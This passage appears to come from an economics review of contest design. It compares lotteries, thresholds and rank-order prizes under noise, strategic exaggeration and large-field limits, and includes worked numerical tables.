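The argument so far takes the distribution of effort as given. When contestants adjust their effort to the rule, averaging two rules no longer averages their results. Suppose prizes are worth 1 and effort x costs x². One rule offers a 25% chance of a prize for an effort of 1/2, and another offers a certain prize for an effort of 1. Under each rule, the expected prize equals the cost of the effort. Now suppose a coin toss decides which rule applies after contestants have chosen their effort. An effort of 1/2 then costs 0.25 for a 12.5% chance, and an effort of 1 costs 1 for a 62.5% chance. Both cost more than the expected prize, so nobody would make any effort.

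Valvassori Bolgè therefore chooses the distribution of effort first and finds the rule afterwards. The argument assumes that effort is perfectly observable and that contestants are identical:

1. Identical contestants must all have the same equilibrium payoff, W. An effort x that anyone uses must therefore win with probability (c(x) + W)/V.
2. These probabilities must average k, so the average cost of effort must be kV − W.
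3. For a given W, the designer's score is linear in the distribution of effort. The extreme points of the set of distributions are those in which everyone makes the same effort. The condition on average cost is one linear constraint, so some best distribution uses at most two effort levels, y₁ and y₂.
4. The rule gives no chance below y₁, the chance from step 1 for y₁ between the two levels, and the chance for y₂ from there upwards. Nobody gains by choosing another effort, because it would cost more than the level below it without improving the chance, or would win nothing.

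In the example with prizes for a quarter of the field, the average of x² must be 1/4 − W. The average of the squares is never less than the square of the average, so average effort can be at most 1/2. A lottery among all who reach an effort of 1/2 achieves this limit. If everyone takes part, each contestant has a 25% chance of winning, which just covers the effort's cost of 1/4. If some stayed out, the chance of winning would be above 25%, and they would gain by joining.

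The designer could instead set a higher threshold t. Contestants then join until the chance of winning falls to t², the cost of reaching the threshold.

| Threshold | Field taking part | Qualifier's chance | Average effort | Winners' effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 49% | 0.36 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 25% | 100% | 0.25 | 1 |

At a threshold of 1, every qualifier wins, as in a large rank-order contest without noise. Average effort is half that in the lottery, although the average cost of effort is 1/4 in both. A designer who cares only about the winners' effort should still choose the threshold of 1. If each unit of effort costs the same as the last, the lottery no longer produces more total effort.

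### Why enough noise reverses the ranking

Noise makes the general problem much harder, because changing the prize for one level of performance changes the chance of winning at every level of effort. Valvassori Bolgè therefore returns to Morgan and colleagues' model and looks for the rule that maximises total effort. The best rule has a single threshold. Contestants who perform above it enter a lottery if noise is below the critical level, and win for certain if noise is above that level.

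The table shows average effort in the earlier example under three rules. Under the second rule, the top half of the field enters a lottery that half of them win.

| Noise σ | Top quarter win | Lottery for top half | Best rule | Qualifier's chance under best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.354 | 0.500 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.280 | 0.395 | 0.500 | 31% |
| 0.2 | 0.323 | 0.456 | 0.500 | 42% |
| 0.3 | 0.395 | 0.456 | 0.500 | 63% |
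| 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.408 | 0.500 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 0.354 | 0.289 | 0.354 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 0.250 | 0.204 | 0.250 | 100% |

With little noise, a small increase in effort greatly improves the chance of passing a threshold. If everyone who passed won for certain, competition would be so intense that many contestants would give up. A lottery among those who pass weakens the incentive just enough to keep everyone competing. When σ is 0.1, for example, the designer sets the threshold at 0.435, slightly below the intended effort of 1/2. Four in five contestants pass, and 31% of those win.

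When performance is very noisy, nobody drops out, but extra effort makes too little difference. A lottery makes this worse. Moving the threshold from the top quarter to the top half raises the density of contestants at the threshold from 3/16 to 1/4, but it halves the value of passing, so the incentive falls from 3/16 to 1/8. The lottery for the top half no longer does better once σ exceeds 1/3. Valvassori Bolgè writes that rewarding the best performers in very noisy contests keeps some contestants out, but in the theorem itself everyone takes part.

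Funders usually justify lotteries by the difficulty of ranking similar proposals. The British Academy, for example, awards some grants by lottery among all proposals that meet a quality threshold. In this model, however, the case for a lottery is strongest when assessment is accurate. The model considers only applicants' effort, and a funder may also want a lottery for fairness or to save reviewers' time.

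The reversal also depends on the kind of noise. Valvassori Bolgè assumes a density whose logarithm is strictly concave, which excludes heavy tails. *Tournaments with a Standard* (Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang, 2024) studies finite contests between identical contestants who must meet a minimum standard to win. If the hazard rate of luck rises, giving the whole prize budget to the best performer is optimal. If it falls, as in some heavy-tailed distributions, the designer should share the budget equally among all who meet the standard or raffle it among them. The best standard is then so low that anyone who makes the intended effort is sure to pass, so contestants no longer compete with one another.

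### How this differs from a direct mechanism

A direct mechanism acts on reported types, and the distribution of types doesn't depend on the rules the designer chooses. Averaging two incentive compatible mechanisms gives another one, because honest reporting is a best choice under each. Valvassori Bolgè's contestants are identical, so they have no types to report. The rule acts on their performance and on the distribution of effort across the whole field, which depends on the rule. The same performance may therefore earn a different chance of a prize when others work harder. Earlier results on extreme points concern functions of types, so Valvassori Bolgè had to adapt them.

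### When contestants differ

Differences between contestants weaken the case for a simple rule. Valvassori Bolgè states, without a detailed proof, that when effort is perfectly observable and there are n types, the best rule may need up to n + 1 steps. Each type may need its own effort level, and the shared budget can add one more. For noiseless contests with many types, the effort-to-prize schedule is easier to use.

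Morgan and colleagues find that making a noisy contest more accurate discourages weak contestants, who can no longer hope for a lucky win, but encourages those near the threshold. Strong contestants can relax because they no longer need a safety margin against bad luck. The weakest contestants drop out first, which reduces effort less than losing typical contestants would. In one numerical example where half the contestants win a prize, perfect accuracy produces the most effort when abilities differ moderately, but some noise is better when they differ only a little or a great deal. In the published version, *The limits of meritocracy*, Morgan, Tumlinson and Várdy (2022) likewise conclude that perfect accuracy may be best only when contestants differ to an intermediate degree.

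## When the limit misleads about a finite contest

The approximation theorems for large contests allow a small error for each contestant, and these errors can add up. If the predicted payoff for each of 1,000 contestants is off by 0.001, the total can be off by one unit. This matters little when the prizes total hundreds of units, but a great deal when the only prize is worth one unit.

### Contestants who inflate their merits

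Li and Qiu (2026), in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, study a designer who wants to give one or more identical items to the most deserving applicants, but the applicants can exaggerate. For example, firms that bid for public contracts may set up shell companies to appear larger, and researchers may inflate their claims.

A contestant's type θ is their true merit, which they can show for free. Sending a higher signal s costs η·(s − θ), where η is the cost per unit of exaggeration. An item is worth 1 to everyone. The designer maximises

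α·(total merit of the winners) + (1 − α)·(total payoff of the contestants),

where α is between 0 and 1. Exaggeration adds nothing to merit, so all effort is waste.

Let Q(θ) be type θ's chance of an item and U(θ) their payoff. If Q never falls as merit rises, incentive compatibility requires three things:

1. U cannot rise faster than η, because a slightly lower type could copy a higher type's signal at an extra cost of η per unit of difference. It also cannot fall.
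2. U cannot exceed Q, because exaggeration never has a negative cost.
3. Wherever contestants exaggerate, U must rise at exactly η. A slightly higher type could send the same signal and save η per unit of difference.

Suppose three contestants compete for one item, their types are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and η is 1. If the highest signal wins, type θ wins with probability θ², which rises at the rate 2θ. Below a type of 1/2, this rate is less than 1, so nobody exaggerates. Above 1/2, payoffs can rise only at the rate 1, and exaggeration uses up the rest of the gain, lowering type θ's payoff by (θ − 1/2)².

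Li and Qiu prove that the best mechanism for identically distributed types divides them into intervals of three kinds:

- In a no-tension interval, the items go to the highest types and nobody exaggerates, because the chance of winning rises too slowly to make it worthwhile.
- In a no-effort interval, the designer uses lotteries that favour higher types only slightly. The chance of winning rises at exactly η, and nobody exaggerates.
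- In an efficient interval, the items go to the highest types, who exaggerate.

The table compares the example's best mechanism when α is 0.8 with a contest in which the highest signal wins. Types between about 0.30 and 0.89 form a no-effort interval. Lower types are in a no-tension interval and higher types are in an efficient one.

| Type | Chance, highest signal wins | Cost | Payoff | Chance, best rule | Cost | Payoff |
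|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 0 | 0.04 | 4% | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 0.01 | 0.35 | 39% | 0 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 0.09 | 0.55 | 59% | 0 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 100% | 0.21 | 0.79 |

The strongest contestants also gain, since they no longer have to outdo rivals who exaggerate in the middle range.

A lottery that only partly reduces exaggeration is never optimal. If any exaggeration remains in a range, payoffs there still rise at rate η, so the lottery gives items to weaker contestants without making anyone better off.

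Virtual values do not help here, because each type's payoff depends in a complicated way on the chances of lower types. The usual extreme-point argument also fails, because an average of two incentive compatible mechanisms may not be incentive compatible. Li and Qiu solve an easier problem without the third condition, then show that the solution satisfies that condition anyway.

### One item and many contestants

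With one item and enough contestants, the best mechanism has the same order of intervals as in the example. As the number of contestants grows, the no-tension interval expands until it covers almost all types. In that interval the item goes to the highest type, so the best rule increasingly resembles winner-takes-all, in which the highest signal always wins.

However, the payoff from winner-takes-all does not approach the best payoff. The table extends the example to more contestants and compares winner-takes-all with a rule that eliminates exaggeration. That rule uses a lottery for types above a cut-off, with chances that rise at the rate 1.

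| Contestants | Winner's merit, winner-takes-all | Total payoff | Lottery covers types above | Winner's merit, lottery | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.724 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.555 | 0.56 | 0.850 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.158 | 0.86 | 0.953 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.032 | 0.96 | 0.985 | 1 |

As the contest grows, the two rules differ over a smaller and smaller range of types, but the winner almost always comes from that range. With 1,000 contestants and winner-takes-all, the chance of winning rises from almost 0 to 100% within a narrow band of types. Payoffs can rise only at the rate 1 across the band, so even a contestant of type 1, who is certain to win, keeps less than 0.01 and spends the rest on exaggeration. A lottery avoids this waste, and it loses little by sometimes passing over the highest type, because everyone near the top is almost equally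 deserving.

Li and Qiu prove that under winner-takes-all in a large field, the contestants' total payoff is at most about 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the item's value. If the highest possible type is 1 and α is 1/2, the best mechanism is therefore at least about 23% better than winner-takes-all in the limit. The difference is much larger in the example, where the lottery gives the designer 93% more than winner-takes-all with 1,000 contestants.

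Recruiting more contestants doesn't solve the problem. In the contests that Chawla and colleagues studied, adding one contestant helped the designer more than setting the best minimum effort. But here, when α is 1/2, the designer's payoff from winner-takes-all falls from 0.81 with three contestants to 0.52 with 1,000.

### Items in proportion to the field

In Li and Qiu's second case, the number of items grows in proportion to the number of contestants, as in public housing or college admissions. In the limit, giving items to the most deserving means giving them to everyone above a cut-off type. Contestants near the cut-off have a strong reason to exaggerate, so the designer should allocate items among them by lottery.

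Suppose half the field can get an item, types are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and η is 4. If the highest signals win, everyone with a type between 1/2 and 3/4 sends a signal of 3/4. Types below 1/2 don't copy them because they would lose more by exaggerating that much than the item is worth. Exaggeration lowers the average payoff across the whole field by 1/8. The designer can avoid this loss by letting the chance of an item rise steadily from zero at type 3/8 to 100% at type 5/8. The average payoff then rises from 3/8 to 1/2, and the merit of the winners, averaged over the whole field, falls by only about 0.003. This rule is the best one whenever α is at most 8/9.

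Everyone between 3/8 and 3/4 gains, and nobody loses. Li and Qiu compare this with Director's law, the claim that public programmes tend to favour the middle class, and with the Turkish proposal to assign some college places by lottery.

### Is this a contradiction?

Li and Qiu's result for one item is compatible with Olszewski and Siegel's because the two results measure different things, although Li and Qiu present theirs as a contrast.

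Olszewski and Siegel approximate individual outcomes and averages per contestant. When a growing number of contestants compete for one item, their limit contains no prizes, so the average payoff approaches zero under any rule. In the example with 1,000 contestants and α = 1/2, the designer's payoff per contestant is about 0.0005 with winner-takes-all and 0.0010 with the lottery. An approximation with an error of 0.001 is too coarse to show which rule is better. Li and Qiu instead compare the designer's total payoffs, and the lottery's total is almost twice that of winner-takes-all.

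The costs also differ. Two contestants who both exaggerate have the same marginal cost of signaling, so strict single crossing fails. But the limit misleads because items are scarce, not because of these costs. Under the same costs, the limit leads to the right kind of rule when the number of items grows in proportion to the field. A designer with one fellowship to award therefore can't rely on the per-contestant limit, however many people apply.

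### One prize or many

Zhang's results also seem to conflict with those of Olszewski and Siegel on how many prizes to give. When each unit of effort is harder than the last, Zhang finds that a single prize can be best, while Olszewski and Siegel recommend many prizes in large contests. Zhang's example with evenly spread private types and a cost of x² shows how both results can hold. The table gives the best prizes for a total budget of 1.

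| Contestants | Best prizes | Total effort | Total effort, single prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.155 | 1.155 |
| 5 | 4/5, 1/5 | 1.291 | 1.278 |
| 6 | 2/3, 4/15, 1/15 | 1.414 | 1.369 |
| 10 | 0.40, 0.27, 0.17, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02, 0.005 | 1.826 | 1.581 |
| 100 | 97 prizes, the largest 0.04 | 5.774 | 1.951 |

Zhang explains the change by the total cost of effort, which measures how hard the contestants compete. With n contestants and a single prize, this cost is (n − 1)/(n + 1) of the budget, which reaches 3/5 with four contestants. With more than four, a single prize would make a few strong contestants work very hard, when effort from the others would cost less. The best prizes therefore become more equal as the field grows, keeping the total cost at 3/5 of the budget but spreading it over more people, which produces more effort.

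The contestants' combined payoff falls to 1/5 of the budget with four contestants and stays there as more are added. A regulator who reduced such a contest from eight contestants to five would therefore lower total effort without raising the contestants' combined payoff.

The limit solution from the research-grant example, 4Bv³, is exact here with four or more contestants. With a total budget of 1 it becomes 4v³/n, which is the expected prize of type v in Zhang's best contest with five or more contestants. With four, the formula becomes v³, the chance of beating three rivals, so a single prize achieves this expected prize. With three, the strongest type would need an expected prize of 4/3, more than the whole budget, so a single prize is the closest the designer can get.

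This suggests a test of whether a contest with identically distributed private types is large enough for the limit solution to be exact. The designer can solve the limit problem and check whether n contestants can receive the expected prizes in its solution. When they can, Zhang's condition for the best contest matches the limit condition. The number of contestants needed depends on the cost of effort. If effort x costs x^(5/4), the limit solution is exact only with eight or more contestants.

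Zhang also proves that if the first bit of effort is almost no burden, a single prize always stops being best once there are enough contestants. This is because even small rewards then draw effort from contestants who have almost no chance of winning a single prize.

Even when the limit gives the right expected prizes, copying its list of prizes can be a mistake. Suppose a designer with five contestants divides the limit schedule into fifths, takes the prize at the middle of each, and scales the prizes to fit the budget. The resulting prizes are about 0.60, 0.28, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.001, and total effort is about 1.25, less than a single prize would produce. With ten contestants, the same method comes within about 1% of the best result.

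### When only the best entry counts

A firm that wants one new product cares about the best entry rather than the average one. Olszewski and Siegel do not use their method for this goal. In *Large All-Pay Auctions with IPV Bidders*, Murto and Välimäki (2017) show what happens at the top of a large rank-order contest with one prize.

In their model, contestants have private values for the prize, drawn from the same distribution between 0 and 1, and each unit of effort costs one unit. As the field grows, the effort of any fixed type below 1 approaches zero, while the effort of type 1 approaches 1. Good and bad luck do not average out, because a contestant's result depends on the single strongest rival. Murto and Välimäki therefore follow the contestants' chances of winning instead of their types:

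1. A contestant of type θ wins with probability F(θ)ⁿ⁻¹. For the strongest contestant, this probability is at most x if all n types satisfy F(θ) ≤ x^(1/(n−1)), which happens with probability x^(n/(n−1)).
2. As n grows, this approaches x. The strongest contestant's chance of winning is therefore equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.
3. In a large field, contestants near the top value the prize at almost 1 and keep almost no payoff, so their effort is almost equal to their chance of winning.
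4. The highest effort is therefore also spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 1/2. The second-highest is spread evenly between 0 and the highest, with an average of 1/4, and the k-th highest averages 1/2ᵏ.

Total effort averages 1, and half of it comes from the winner. The best entry remains unpredictable however large the field becomes.

Murto and Välimäki also derive a formula for several prizes. The average highest effort is half the first prize, plus a quarter of the second, plus an eighth of the third, and so on. A single prize of 1 produces an average highest effort of 1/2, while ten prizes of 1/10 produce about 1/10. Total effort approaches 1 in both cases, so a designer who looked only at the total would see no difference.

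The rules can also change the winner's effort without changing the total. In a war of attrition, contestants drop out one by one, and the winner exerts only as much effort as the runner-up. Murto and Välimäki find that the winner and runner-up each exert an average effort of about 0.355.

Barbieri and Serena (2020), in *Winner's Effort Maximization in Large Contests*, vary the order in which identical contestants move. They find that when there are very many contestants, the winner's effort ranges from near zero, if they all move at once, to close to one third of the prize's value, if they move one after another. In a simple lottery where 100 identical contestants move at once for a prize of 100, total effort is 99, but the winner exerts only 0.99.

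### One stronger rival

Olszewski and Siegel show that a stronger field raises average effort in the limit. But if there is only one prize, a stronger rival can lower total effort, however large the field is.

Suppose 1,000 contestants have known values of 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1 and compete for one prize. Only the two strongest take part. If the strongest contestant's value rises from 1 to 2, expected total effort falls from about 1 to 0.75. This fall of 0.00025 per contestant disappears in the limit, but the organiser loses a quarter of the total effort.

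### How large is large enough?

Olszewski and Siegel don't specify in their main proofs how many contestants are enough for the limit to be a good approximation, but they also derived a rate of convergence. According to their later paper, an error of ε requires roughly ln(1/ε)/ε² contestants, up to a constant factor. Reducing the guaranteed error from 10% to 1% therefore takes about 200 times as many.

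This size is sufficient, but averages can converge much faster. Suppose half the contestants can win identical prizes, which a contestant of type v values at v. Types are private and evenly spread between 0 and 1, and each unit of effort lowers a contestant's payoff by one unit. The table compares exact equilibrium efforts with the limit.

| Contestants | Average effort | Effort of type 0.51 | Effort of type 0.6 |
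|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.227 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.248 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.250 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Limit | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With 100 contestants, the limit predicts average effort to within about 1%, but it predicts almost twice the true effort for type 0.51. An organiser could rely on the limit here to estimate total effort, but the contest would need to be much larger for the limit to predict how borderline contestants will behave.

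Li and Qiu state how many contestants are enough for one part of their result to hold. Suppose there is one item, and the density of types is always at least b and never falls faster than at rate d. Then 2 + d/b² contestants are enough to guarantee that the no-tension interval comes first, followed by the no-effort interval and then the efficient one, although some of these may be empty. For example, if the density falls steadily from 1.5 at type 0 to 0.5 at type 1, six contestants are enough.
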